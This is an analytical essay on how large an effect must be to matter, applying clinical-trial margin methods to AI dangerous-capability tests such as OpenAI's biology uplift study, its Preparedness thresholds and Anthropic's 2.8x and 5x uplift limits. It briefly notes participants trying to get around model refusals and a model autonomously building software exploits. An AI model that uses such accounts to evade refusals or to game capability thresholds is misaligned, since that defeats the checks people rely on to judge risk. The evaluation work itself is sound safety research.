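An anchor links an unfamiliar score to something people already understand. Suppose patients with arthritis rate their pain on a 100-point scale before and after treatment, and then say whether they feel much better, a little better, the same or worse. Those who answer "a little better" have improved by 14 points on average, and those who answer "the same" by 5. The important difference is 14 points, or 9 if the analyst subtracts the average change in patients who felt the same. Some researchers instead use an objective anchor, such as reading 15 more letters on an eye chart.

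Hislop and colleagues list several problems with asking patients how much they have improved. Patients may misremember how they felt before treatment. Their idea of an acceptable state may change during the illness, and grateful patients may report more improvement than they feel. A figure from newly diagnosed patients may not apply to people who have been ill for decades, and a loss of 9 points may matter more than a gain of 9. Someone must also decide whether "a little better" is enough. Some researchers avoid relying on memory by having patients compare themselves with one another rather than with how they used to be, but some patients don't want to discuss their illness with strangers.

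### Asking for opinions

Opinion-seeking is easier and works for any outcome, including death. Researchers can also ask how large a difference would make a doctor change treatment, so that the answer takes side effects and inconvenience into account. In one of Hislop and colleagues' examples, six experts were asked what difference on a joint-tenderness index would be important in a hypothetical trial of two arthritis drugs. After three Delphi rounds by post, the range of their answers (5.7) was still larger than the median (5.5).

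The main danger is in the choice of respondents. Patients and doctors may give very different answers, and the few who reply to a survey may not represent the rest. For *Effect sizes in ongoing randomized controlled critical care trials*, researchers asked 6,243 subscribers of a medical newsletter how probable a real effect was in each of several ongoing trials, and received 166 complete replies. For most of the trials, the answers ranged from 0% to 100%.

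Hislop and colleagues found evidence that results from the anchor method agree with an independent standard, but they found no such evidence for opinion-seeking. This is a serious gap for anyone setting a capability margin, because expert opinion may be the only basis available.

### M1 and M2

A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new drug is worse than an existing one by no more than a set margin. Researchers often run such trials because giving patients a placebo would be unethical when an effective drug already exists. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines two margins in *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2016). M1 is the full effect, relative to a placebo, that researchers can count on the existing drug having in the new trial. M2 is the largest loss of that effect that is clinically acceptable, and it cannot exceed M1.

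In an invented example, older trials showed that an established heart drug cut deaths within a year from 20% to 12%, a benefit of 8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5 to 11). Cautious statisticians use the lower end of the interval, so M1 is 5 points. They might set it lower if other care has improved since and the drug now adds less. Cardiologists then judge that a new drug with milder side effects should keep at least half of those 5 points, so M2 is 2.5 points.

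The new trial gives each drug to 500 patients, and 60 die on the old drug and 61 on the new one. The death rate is 0.2 percentage points higher on the new drug, with an upper confidence bound of about 4.2 points (using 1.96 standard errors, the usual figure for drug approval). That bound is below M1, so the new drug very probably beats a placebo, but it is above M2, so the trial has not shown that the new drug keeps enough of the old drug's benefit. With 2,000 patients in each group and the same death rates, the upper bound would fall to 2.2 points, and the drug would pass both tests.

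Drug companies objected to M2 because it is a judgement, whereas M1 comes from records. Commenting on the FDA's 2010 draft, EFSPI, a federation of statisticians in the European pharmaceutical industry, said that M1 should suffice and called the decision on M2 "subjective and probably in many cases not well-understood". Placebo trials do require only an effect greater than zero, but a drug that satisfies only M1 might lack nearly all the benefit of a treatment that patients could have had instead. The FDA kept M2 and, according to Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes*, did not supply the clearer definition that companies had wanted. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) is a draft replacement for the agency's advice on margins, and consultation on it ran until May 2026.

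### What doctors expected and what they demanded

In the mid-1980s, British researchers began asking doctors to "place your bets" before a trial, as *External data required timely response by the Trial Steering-Data Monitoring Committee* recounts. In an early case, a trial of neutron therapy for pelvic cancers, interviewers asked ten clinicians and physicists how much better than ordinary radiotherapy it would have to be before they recommended it as routine treatment. Spiegelhalter, Freedman and Parmar (1994), in *Bayesian Approaches to Randomized Trials*, report that on average the ten wanted one-year survival to rise from 50% to 61.5%. They gave a 26% chance that neutrons were that good and a 28% chance that neutrons were worse than the existing treatment. In the early results, the death rate was about one and a half times as high in the neutron group, and the investigators stopped recruiting.

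The two CHART trials applied the same approach to a new schedule of radiotherapy. CHART (continuous hyperfractionated accelerated radiotherapy) compresses a course of six or seven weeks into 12 days, with three small doses every day, including weekends. Before the trials began in 1990, clinicians completed a questionnaire by Parmar, Spiegelhalter and Freedman. They divided their belief among possible results, from 10 points worse than standard treatment to 30 points better. They also gave a "range of equivalence", within which they would have no clear preference between the treatments. The top of that range was the benefit they would demand before switching.

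Nine clinicians answered for the head and neck cancer trial, where they could expect 45% of patients on standard treatment to be alive and disease-free after two years. Five would have switched to CHART for an improvement of 10 points, two wanted 15 and two wanted 20. A trial designed to detect a 10-point improvement needs about four times as many patients as one designed to detect 20. The clinicians also disagreed about how much improvement to expect. One gave a 60% probability to a single five-point band, another spread the probability over all eight bands, and two clinicians chose entirely different bands. Spiegelhalter and colleagues averaged the nine distributions and got a median expected gain of 11 points, which is less than the 13 points the clinicians wanted on average before switching. The averaged distribution also gave an 8% chance that CHART would do harm.

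They point out that doctors who join a trial often expect a new treatment to help about as much as they would require before using it. These doctors are undecided, so it is ethical to assign treatments at random, but the similarity also leads people to confuse the expected benefit with the required one. The trial's designers had used a third number, a target of 15 points.

*Incorporating Bayesian Ideas into Health-Care Evaluation* (Spiegelhalter, 2004) reports that, for the lung cancer trial, 11 clinicians expected a gain of 10 percentage points in two-year survival but said they would need 13.5. The trial found a gain of 9 points, with a 95% interval from 3 to 15, according to *A nomogram for P values*. The clinicians' forecast was very good, but the gain was smaller than they had required.

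By then, the committee monitoring the trial had lowered the demand to 7 points, because CHART was less toxic and less inconvenient than the clinicians had feared. Spiegelhalter calls this "shifting of the goalposts" entirely reasonable. The argument is sound, since the clinicians had asked for 13.5 points partly to make up for side effects. But the committee had been seeing survival results every year, and the final figure lay between the old demand and the new one. Asking the clinicians beforehand what they would demand if side effects were mild, moderate or severe would have been safer. An AI panel could likewise set different margins for models with weak and strong safeguards.

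### When researchers cannot agree what matters

Doctors at least share an outcome that everyone cares about. In *Expert opinions on the smallest effect size of interest*, Riesthuis, Mangiulli and colleagues (2022) asked psychologists who study false memories a similar question. The smallest effect size of interest is psychology's term for a margin. The psychologists read scenarios about studies that used three standard laboratory methods to test how something, such as therapy, affects the formation of false memories. In one method, people study a list of related words and later "remember" a word that was not on it. In another, they witness an event and then receive misleading details about it. In the third, they have to invent answers about things that never happened. For each scenario, the psychologists gave the smallest effect that would matter in practice and the smallest that would matter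 for theory, and explained their answers.

The experts reached no clear consensus. Many tended to accept small effects or "any difference that leads to a p < .05", especially for theory. The second answer doesn't set a margin, because the smallest difference that reaches p < .05 depends on the size of the study. Specialists who give this answer may never have had to consider how large an effect would change a decision.

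Riesthuis and colleagues think disagreement is acceptable as long as researchers justify their choices. That is reasonable for a scientific literature, where each reader can apply a different standard, but a capability rule needs one number. The memory researchers may have disagreed partly because they don't decide what happens in court. A later project, *Through the Lens of Legal Professionals*, put the question to 97 judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and other legal professionals in the Netherlands and Belgium.

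### The inflated literature

Gelman, Krefman and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation*, have a more basic objection to asking experts. Journals prefer significant results, and in a small study only an overestimate is likely to be significant. Experts read those journals and add their own hopes, so their estimates may repeat the exaggeration while appearing independent. If a team plans for an effect of 4 points and the true effect is 1 point, it needs 16 times as many participants as it planned for.

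In 1993, the death rate in the CHART lung trial appeared to be 37% lower with CHART (p = 0.001). Parmar, Griffiths and colleagues believe a conventional stopping rule would probably have ended the trial early. The committee continued the trial, and the final reduction was 24%.

A British trial of stomach cancer surgery is a clearer case of experts being misled. Japanese surgeons had reported nearly double the usual Western survival with a more radical operation, but their studies had not assigned patients to operations at random. In 1986 the trial's organisers asked 26 surgeons how much they expected the radical operation to improve five-year survival, and the average answer was 9.4 percentage points (Fayers, Cuschieri and colleagues, 1999, *Sample size calculation for clinical trials*). The trial found no benefit, and twice as many patients died soon after the radical operation as after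 the less radical one.

| Trial | Experts | Expected gain (points) | Demanded gain (points) | Result (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHART, lung | 11 | 10 | 13.5 | 9 |
| CHART, head and neck | 9 | 11 | 13 | About 2, not significant |
| Stomach surgery | 26 | 9.4 | 10.8 | No benefit |

The head and neck figure is the final hazard ratio, 0.95, converted to the scale the clinicians had used. In two of the three trials, the experts expected a far larger effect than the trial found.

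One answer is to consult more sceptics. The three surgeons on the stomach trial's steering committee expected survival to improve by 13.1 points and would have switched operations for a gain of 7. The whole group expected a smaller gain and would have needed a larger one to switch. The committee based the trial's size on its own expectations and recruited 400 patients. When Fayers and colleagues repeated the survey in 1994, before anyone had seen the survival results, the three surgeons expected a gain of only 9.5 points. With that smaller gain, and the higher survival they now expected from the standard operation, the trial would have needed about 1,000 patients.

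Statisticians can also build the scepticism into the analysis. For the CHART lung trial, they imagined a sceptic who thought CHART probably made no difference and saw only a 5% chance of a benefit as large as the trial's target. When they combined this view with the data, the estimated reduction in the death rate was 21% in 1992 and 19% at the end. The estimate from the data alone fell from 45% to 24% over the same period.

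Gelman and colleagues would still ask experts, but with a different question. An expert starts with a plausible effect in people for whom the treatment works as intended, then considers how much less it will do for others and how many will not respond at all. By default, they halve the effect to allow for variation and halve it again for people who do not respond. They tried versions of the interview on only three researchers, one of whom did not change their estimate. If the doctors' expectations in the table are the starting point, dividing them by four would have brought the forecast closer to the truth in two trials but made an accurate forecast worse in the lung trial.

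That correction is risky when the effect is a feared harm, because underestimating the harm can let a dangerous model through, whereas overestimating an effect in a drug trial wastes money. If an analyst counts only a quarter of the risk that a panel attaches to each extra point on a hacking test, a margin of 10 points becomes 40 under the same government limit on risk.

The objection also applies more to the benefit surgeons expect than to the benefit they require, because an inflated literature can mislead them about what an operation achieves without changing how many extra survivors would justify its risks. The surgeons' average range of equivalence hardly moved in eight years, from 4.6–10.8 points to 5.4–10.6. This is only partly reassuring for a capability margin, because experts must forecast what a test result will lead to before anyone can say whether it is acceptable.

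### Where the comparison with medicine fails

The rules for running a good clinical trial carry over to AI fairly well. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) adapts them into 33 guidelines for studies of people working with and without AI, including an assessment of practical significance. But its priorities differ from those of testing for dangerous capabilities. It sets the significance level for new causal claims at 0.005, to guard against reporting an effect that isn't there. At that level, an uplift study needs about 70% more participants than at the usual 0.05 to keep the same chance of detecting a real danger.

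Medicine's best sources for a margin are not available for catastrophic misuse. An anchor requires people who have lived through the change and can say whether it mattered to them. Thousands of arthritis patients can do that, but nobody can compare life before and after novices became 9 points better at making a pathogen. There is also no M1, because no past trials have measured how many attacks a given gain in capability causes. That leaves a judgement like M2, but without the past trial data that limits how large M2 can be.

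In AI, catastrophes are also too rare to test experts' forecasts against. The CHART lung trial recorded 444 deaths within about six years, enough to show that its clinicians had forecast well and the head and neck clinicians had not. Suppose a new model raises the yearly probability of a catastrophic attack from 1% to 1.2%. By the sample-size formula for an ordinary test, we would need more than 33,000 years of observation with the model, and as many without it, to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase.

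## OpenAI's 2024 biology study: a result without an agreed margin

Since developers cannot wait for attacks to happen, they can instead measure how much a model helps people plan them. In January 2024, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* reported what was then the largest study of whether an AI model helps people find information about biological threats. The company wanted a "tripwire", a test that would warn it when more caution was needed with a model. OpenAI measured a gain but had not decided beforehand how large a gain would matter.

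### The experiment

The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use both the internet and GPT-4, so each comparison was between two sets of about 25 people. Everyone did the same five written tasks, which biosecurity specialists at the consultancy Gryphon Scientific designed. A specialist marked the answers out of 10 without knowing who had used the model, and a second specialist checked the marks.

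| Average gain with GPT-4 (points out of 10) | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

None of these gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of tests it had run. GPT-4 made no clear difference to the originality of the answers, the time they took or how hard people found the tasks.

The experts seem to have gained more than the students, but OpenAI gave them a research version of GPT-4 that answers dangerous questions directly. The students had the standard version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals. The gains in completeness are also hard to interpret, because people with GPT-4 wrote longer answers, and those without it may have found the same details but not written them down.

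On two of the five tasks, GPT-4 raised the students to the level of the experts who worked without it. This comparison is easier to grasp than a difference of a quarter of a point, and it could have served as an anchor like those used in medicine. OpenAI did not want to draw strong conclusions from it because the students were older and more experienced than intended.

### Why 8 out of 10?

An average gain of 0.88 points can hide large gains for a few people, just as average pain scores can in drug trials. Large gains for a few would be more worrying than a small gain for everybody, because a slightly better plan that still fails harms nobody. OpenAI therefore counted how many people in each group scored at least 8 for accuracy on each task. More people reached 8 with GPT-4 on almost every task, but again the differences were not statistically significant.

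OpenAI said it used a cut-off of this kind because scores close to 10 were concerning, even though only a 10 meant success at a step. It tried other cut-offs in an appendix. On four of the five tasks, very few people scored 9 or 10, so cut-offs at those scores gave little information. With cut-offs of 7 and 8, more experts reached the cut-off when they had GPT-4, and the effect over all five tasks was moderately large but not statistically significant.

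OpenAI did not explain why it preferred 8 to 7, or say whether it had chosen 8 before seeing the scores. It also did not report asking the Gryphon specialists about the cut-off, though they were well placed to judge what an answer scoring 7 would let somebody do. The choice made little difference here, but it might matter in a study where the two cut-offs led to different conclusions.

A cut-off defines a worrying answer, but setting a margin also requires deciding how many *additional* worrying answers matter, which is harder. The CHART clinicians supplied such a number for extra survivors, but OpenAI had no equivalent. If 4 people in 25 had scored 8 or higher without GPT-4 and 6 had done so with it, OpenAI would have had no basis for calling the difference alarming or trivial.

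### Why "not significant" could not mean "safe"

For each task, OpenAI used Barnard's exact test to compare the numbers of high scorers with and without GPT-4. The test calculates how often chance would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one if GPT-4 had no effect. It works with small groups, but real effects are still hard to detect in them. If GPT-4 doubled the number of high scorers from 4 in 25 to 8 in 25, the difference would be only about 1.3 standard errors, well short of statistical significance. A one-sided test at the 5% level needs about 85 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling from 16% to 32%.

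The Bonferroni correction made detection even harder. A researcher who runs 50 independent tests at the 5% level has a 92% chance of at least one false alarm, and the correction prevents this by dividing the 5% by the number of tests. OpenAI compared average scores on five measures for each of five tasks in two groups. That makes 50 tests, which would lower the threshold for significance from 0.05 to 0.001. With 25 people on each side of a comparison, a test that would detect an effect 80% of the time without the correction would detect it only about a quarter of the time with it.

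According to a footnote, if OpenAI had tested only total accuracy, and so had not needed to correct for multiple tests, "this difference would be statistically significant". It is unclear from the footnote whether that means the difference for the experts, the students or both.

Vaccaro and colleagues' later advice against strict corrections in safety research applies well to this case. The Bonferroni correction is harsher than necessary when measures overlap, as accuracy and completeness surely do. But dropping the correction would have been wrong, because anyone who picks the most striking of 50 results afterwards will usually find one that looks significant. Clinical trials avoid this problem by naming one primary outcome in advance. If OpenAI had named total accuracy as its primary outcome, it could have tested it at the full 5% level and reported a significant gain.

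Even that would have shown only that GPT-4 probably helped, not whether it helped enough to matter. A rule-out test would have been more useful, and the footnote allows a rough one. Suppose the footnote refers to the experts' gain of 0.88 points. For that gain to be significant, the amount added to it to get the upper confidence bound must be smaller than the gain, so the bound lies between 0.88 and 1.76. GPT-4 would have passed with a margin of 2 points and failed with a margin of half a point. The published averages and the footnote are not enough to tell whether it would have passed with a margin of 1 point.

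OpenAI summed up its finding as "at most a mild uplift". That phrase suggests an upper bound, which the study did not report, and a standard for what would be more than mild. The design may also have understated the help GPT-4 could give, because participants had five hours, the model had no browsing or data-analysis tools, and some people who could have used it chose not to. But written answers exaggerate the danger in one respect, because someone with a good plan must still carry it out in a laboratory.

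OpenAI concluded that the research version of GPT-4 may help experts find information about biological threats, and it did not claim to have shown that GPT-4 was safe. It also warned that standard statistical methods aim to avoid false alarms, which in this field could do far less harm than a missed danger.

### Two questions left open

OpenAI wrote that it was "uncertain about the meaningfulness of the increases" and called for research into how large an effect would matter. It also suggested that the answer would change over time. If more people can use laboratories that turn written instructions into physical results, the same gain in information becomes more dangerous.

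The study ended with two questions. The first was how to set tripwires ahead of time, and whether people could agree on rules of thumb for when a result should change their view of the risk. The second was how to analyse the results without missing dangers. A rule-out test is a reasonable answer to the second question, but it needs a margin, so it depends on an answer to the first.

More participants would not have settled how large a gain matters. OpenAI limited the number partly because every participant learned something about biological threats, and it planned to use the data to decide the size of its next study. But like a pilot study in medicine, the data could show only which gains were realistic, not which were important. If OpenAI had sized its next study to detect a gain of 0.88 points, it would have used GPT-4's own performance to define how large a gain counts as dangerous.

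Later in 2024, OpenAI tested experts and novices again for GPT-4o's system card, a report on the model's safety. The company rated the biological risk "Low", the lowest of the four levels it then used.

### High and Critical

OpenAI dropped "Low" and "Medium" when it rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, because neither level had affected what it did. The two remaining thresholds are as follows, slightly shortened:

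| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a threat without human intervention |
| Cyber security | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
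| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Automates AI research fully, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

Only the last entry contains a number that a tester could compare with a measurement. The other thresholds depend on words such as "meaningful", "reasonably" and "many". OpenAI defines the harm it wants to prevent more exactly, as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But it does not quantify how much likelier such harm may become before a model counts as High.

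The framework partly answers the 2024 question about tripwires. OpenAI now runs automated tests with "indicative thresholds", scores that it has chosen in advance as signs that a model may have reached High or Critical. Crossing a threshold is only part of the evidence that the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, weighs in making a "holistic judgment". The company's top management can accept or reject the group's recommendations. The scores are not in the framework, and the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that the framework does not discuss the details of the tests.

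OpenAI soon had to apply the High threshold to biology. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* reported in June 2025 that the company's executives expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the threshold. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can use a computer, as High. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, citing the company's tests and outside experts, said that without safeguards the system could give advice "closer to a subject matter expert" (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI also treated GPT-5 as High, though it acknowledged that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

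This is almost the opposite of how an ordinary significance test works. In 2024 OpenAI reported a lack of conclusive evidence under a reassuring headline, but by 2025 such a lack was no longer enough to avoid safeguards. Without a margin, though, outsiders can't tell how good a result would have to be for OpenAI to treat such a model as below High.

### Numbers in the latest system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does give numbers. It uses four question-and-answer tests of practical laboratory knowledge to judge whether the model is High in biology:

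| Test | Experts who set the standard | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 36 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published laboratory methods | 19 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge | Not stated | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished laboratory methods | 12 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers so that a model cannot look harmless by declining to answer. This scoring rule decides the result on the test of hands-on knowledge. Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds. OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution, but said laboratory studies might change that conclusion.

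Experts supplied these thresholds by taking the tests, and did not have to say how large a difference would matter. Three of the thresholds are the score that about 80% of the experts failed to beat, and the fourth is the score from the experts' most common answer to each question. Anybody can check thresholds set this way, but OpenAI does not explain why it chose the 80th percentile. The average virologist scored 22.1%, so a threshold at the average would have been 9 points lower. With only 12 or 19 experts, the 80th percentile also depends on the scores of a few people. Even if a model beats most virologists on a written test, it is unclear how much it would help a novice in a laboratory.

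For the Critical threshold in biology, OpenAI used four tests in which the model predicts the results of experiments. It set the thresholds for three of them after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. For each of the three, it says that setting a threshold "is difficult" and calls its approach preliminary. It publishes the resulting scores but not the experts' individual answers, so readers cannot tell whether the 14 nearly agreed or were as divided as the CHART clinicians. Astra fell short on all four tests. It came closest on the fourth, whose threshold was based on expert guidance but not the survey, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600.

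All these numbers are cut-offs for a model's own score. None is a margin for uplift, though OpenAI's competitor Anthropic has set numerical limits on uplift. OpenAI also doesn't state a tolerance for near misses, such as how close to 0.600 a score may come before the company acts.

In cyber security, OpenAI could rely more on direct demonstration. Its staff gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and supervised it without offering ideas. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and 12 hours later it had one on the official release. It also broke into a well-defended operating system within 12 hours. A margin is less necessary when a model does what the threshold describes, though somebody must still decide how many systems count as "many". Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, found that it solved 86 of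 226 challenges on real software and hardware but did not successfully attack any fully hardened target. OpenAI still judged that Astra had reached Critical.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, again rated the company's newest models Critical for cyber security and High for biology. It also rated the larger one, GPT-6.2 Astra, High for AI self-improvement. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) noted slightly lower results on the High-level biology tests and a little progress on the Critical-level ones. He doubted that the models deserved a Critical rating in biology but was "not so confident that they don't".

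## Anthropic's uplift limits of 2.8 and 5 times

In May 2025 Anthropic published limits on how much uplift is too much, which OpenAI's biology study had lacked. The limits, in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, apply to a trial in which people planned a biological attack with or without a model's help. Anthropic would consider the risk acceptable if a model multiplied people's scores by 2.8 or less, and the added risk significant if it multiplied them by 5 or more.

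### The planning trial

Anthropic wanted to know whether either model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, obtain and use weapons capable of mass harm. A model that crosses this capability threshold must have the company's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which include stronger security and safeguards aimed mainly at biological weapons.

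Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

| Group | Average score | Ratio to control | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | | |
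| With Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 | 17 |
| With Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 | 38 |

Every participant made at least one critical error. The Sonnet 4 group used an early version of the model that was probably less capable than the released one.

Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4 was below the threshold and released it with its ordinary protections. Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was also in the acceptable range, but Anthropic thought it too close to the limit to rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. Deloitte's specialists had also questioned the model for three days and found substantially increased risk in some parts of the process. Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections as a precaution. It in effect applied a tolerance but did not publish it, so an outsider cannot tell whether Anthropic would have cleared the model at a ratio of 2.3.

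### Where the limits came from

Anthropic attributes both limits to a "threat analysis". It says it is unsure how uplift in a test carries over to the real world, and that its best estimates "rely on a probabilistic model". It does not describe that model, name the people who supplied its inputs or state how much risk it considers acceptable. It says it asked experts about tacit knowledge, meaning practical skill that is hard to learn from a text. They generally agreed that tacit knowledge matters, though some thought its importance as a barrier might be overstated. It is unclear whether experts also supplied the figures behind the 2.8 limit.

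To judge the limit, a reader would need to know both the risk without the model and the increase that Anthropic will accept. Suppose the yearly probability of a catastrophic biological attack is 0.1% without AI and uplift multiplies it directly. An uplift of 2.8 times would raise it to 0.28%, and 5 times to 0.5%. If the starting probability were 1%, the same limits would allow it to reach 2.8% and 5%. Someone who would tolerate a rise from 0.1% to 0.5% might well object to a rise from 1% to 5%.

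Anthropic calls written trials "substantially weaker proxies" for real attacks, because an attacker also needs materials, practical skill and persistence. To be conservative, it still adopted a "similar" limit for the trial. This suggests that the threat analysis concerned real-world success and that Anthropic applied its result to written trial scores. That is cautious if a model helps less in a laboratory than in a written trial.

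But a limit that looks conservative for scores may allow a much larger rise in the chance of a successful attack. Suppose an attack has ten steps, and a person's chance of getting each one right equals their average score. At 25%, the chance of getting all ten right is about one in a million. At 63%, it is about 1%. The score is 2.5 times as high, but the chance of success is about 10,000 times as high. These figures are only an illustration, because real steps aren't independent or equally hard, and attackers can try again.

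Critics disagree about whether the trial understates or overstates the risk. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments put too much weight on tacit knowledge and may create a false sense of security. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. Sceptics of the danger reply that written tests leave out the hardest parts, such as getting unnoticed access to a well-equipped laboratory. Anthropic has funded longer studies of laboratory skills to find out more.

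### Secrecy and outside review

Anthropic withholds some of its thresholds and results for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons because they are sensitive, but it gives its complete assessment to outside partners who test its models. It has not published Deloitte's rubric either. A list of the critical steps in making a weapon, with notes on where people go wrong, would help someone who wanted to make one, so there is good reason to withhold it.

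Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, accept part of this argument, but they point out that developers also omit harmless details, such as the range of possible scores. The amount of risk that Anthropic finds acceptable is arguably another such detail, since disclosing it would teach an attacker nothing. Ho and Berg add that developers have an incentive to test too little or to under-report what they find, because a worrying result means more safety work and delay. They would trust tests by government institutes and independent organisations more. Even so, they thought Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating ASL-3, because the available evidence could not rule out the danger.

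Secrecy can also limit what the developer knows. The US National Nuclear Security Administration tests Claude for nuclear and radiological risks but gives Anthropic only high-level results and guidance. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) describes a similar difficulty with the next biological threshold, which then concerned helping a second-tier state weapons programme to match a first-tier one. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed it but found this "less clear" than it would have liked. The company had a limited understanding of the states involved and of how a model's abilities would translate into risk, partly because of restrictions on information. The people who know most about such programmes may be forbidden to explain their estimates, and protocols such as Delphi and IDEA work poorly when experts can't exchange reasons.

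Confidential review is a possible compromise. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, has examined Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automated AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to indicate where its conclusions rest on non-public evidence. A reviewer with similar access to the biological threat analysis could say publicly whether the analysis supports a limit of 2.8 without revealing anything about how to make a weapon.

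### A ratio on a scale that ends at 100%

Some of the checking requires no secret information. Ho and Berg noticed that, with a control group at 25%, five times the baseline is 125%. Scores may be able to exceed 100%, but Anthropic does not give the range. If 100% is the maximum, a model that enabled everyone to write a perfect plan would have an uplift of only 4 times, so no model could have reached the limit for significant added risk.

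The 2.8 limit corresponds to a score of 70%, so Opus 4 was 7 points below it. With a different control group, the same two limits would have meant something else:

| Control group's score | Score at 2.8 times | Gain at 2.8 times (points) | Score at 5 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 18 | 50% |
| 20% | 56% | 36 | 100% |
| 25% | 70% | 45 | 125% |
| 40% | 112% | 72 | 200% |

If the control group scores more than about 36%, even an uplift of 2.8 times is impossible, because scores can't exceed 100%. Anthropic measures success against what people could do with the tools of 2023, which should stop the baseline from rising as AI improves. But the control group's score also depends on who takes part and how the graders mark. If the control group in the Opus 4 trial had averaged 22% instead of 25%, Opus 4's 63% would have been an uplift of almost 2.9 times, above the 2.8 limit.

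Adding the same number of points to everyone's score lowers the uplift ratio. If Deloitte's rubric had included another easy item that gave each participant 10 more percentage points, the averages would have risen from 25% and 63% to 35% and 73%. The uplift would have fallen from 2.5 to 2.1 times, although Opus 4 helped people just as much, and the difference would have stayed at 38 points.

When the baseline is high, a limit on the ratio can also be much laxer than one on the difference. In this trial, 2.8 times meant a gain of 45 points. If a later model raised novices' scores from 40% to 95%, making their plans almost perfect, the gain of 55 points would exceed a 45-point limit, but the ratio of 2.4 would be within the limit of 2.8.

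The ratios that Vaccaro and colleagues prefer are more informative when success is very rare without the model. A baseline as high as 25% creates a serious problem, because even a perfect score is only four times the baseline. A developer could avoid this by setting one limit on the ratio and another on the score that people reach with the model, and treating the threshold as crossed when either limit is reached.

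Anthropic may have meant something like this. Its full upper limit is "total uplift ≥ 5× (or raw uplift ≥ 0.8)", and Anthropic does not explain the part in brackets. If "raw uplift" means a difference of 80 points, people with the model would have had to score 105%, which is also impossible. If it means a score of 80%, a model would reach the limit at an uplift of only 3.2 times, not 5. The two conditions match if "raw uplift" is a difference and the control group scores 20%, because both then require a perfect score. Anthropic may have chosen the pair for that reason, or the match may be a coincidence.

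### How uncertain the ratio was

The averages came from very small groups, and Anthropic's description of the trial does not define the figures after the ± signs. Taking the most extreme combinations, the uplift from Opus 4 could be as low as 50/38, or 1.3 times, and as high as 76/12, or 6.3 times. It is unlikely that both averages were off by that much in opposite directions, so a better upper confidence bound is

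R × exp(1.645 × √[(s₁/m₁)² + (s₀/m₀)²])

where R is the measured ratio, m₁ and m₀ are the average scores with and without the model, and s₁ and s₀ are their standard errors. The result depends on what the ± signs mean:

| Meaning of ± | Upper bound, Opus 4 | Upper bound, Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation among 9 people | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| 95% confidence interval | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Standard error | 6.4 | 4.4 |

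Opus 4 fails a rule-out test at 2.8 however the published figures are interpreted, which supports Anthropic's decision. The case for Sonnet 4 is weaker, because the model passes comfortably if the figures are standard deviations, is borderline if they are confidence intervals, and fails if they are standard errors. Anthropic had other evidence about Sonnet 4, including Deloitte's finding that it was clearly less capable than Opus 4, but a reader can't tell from the published figures whether this trial alone would have cleared it.

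If the true uplift from Opus 4 was 2.53 times and the ± figures are standard deviations, Anthropic would have needed a larger trial, with about 190 people in each group, for an 80% chance of showing that the uplift was below 2.8 times. The drawback is that each participant would have spent up to two days planning a biological attack.

### Middle zones and missing lines

Anthropic distinguishes tests that can rule a threshold out from tests that can show a model has crossed it, and an uplift result between 2.8 and 5 times does neither. A middle zone is a sensible way to acknowledge uncertainty, as long as the developer has decided what to do when a result falls there.

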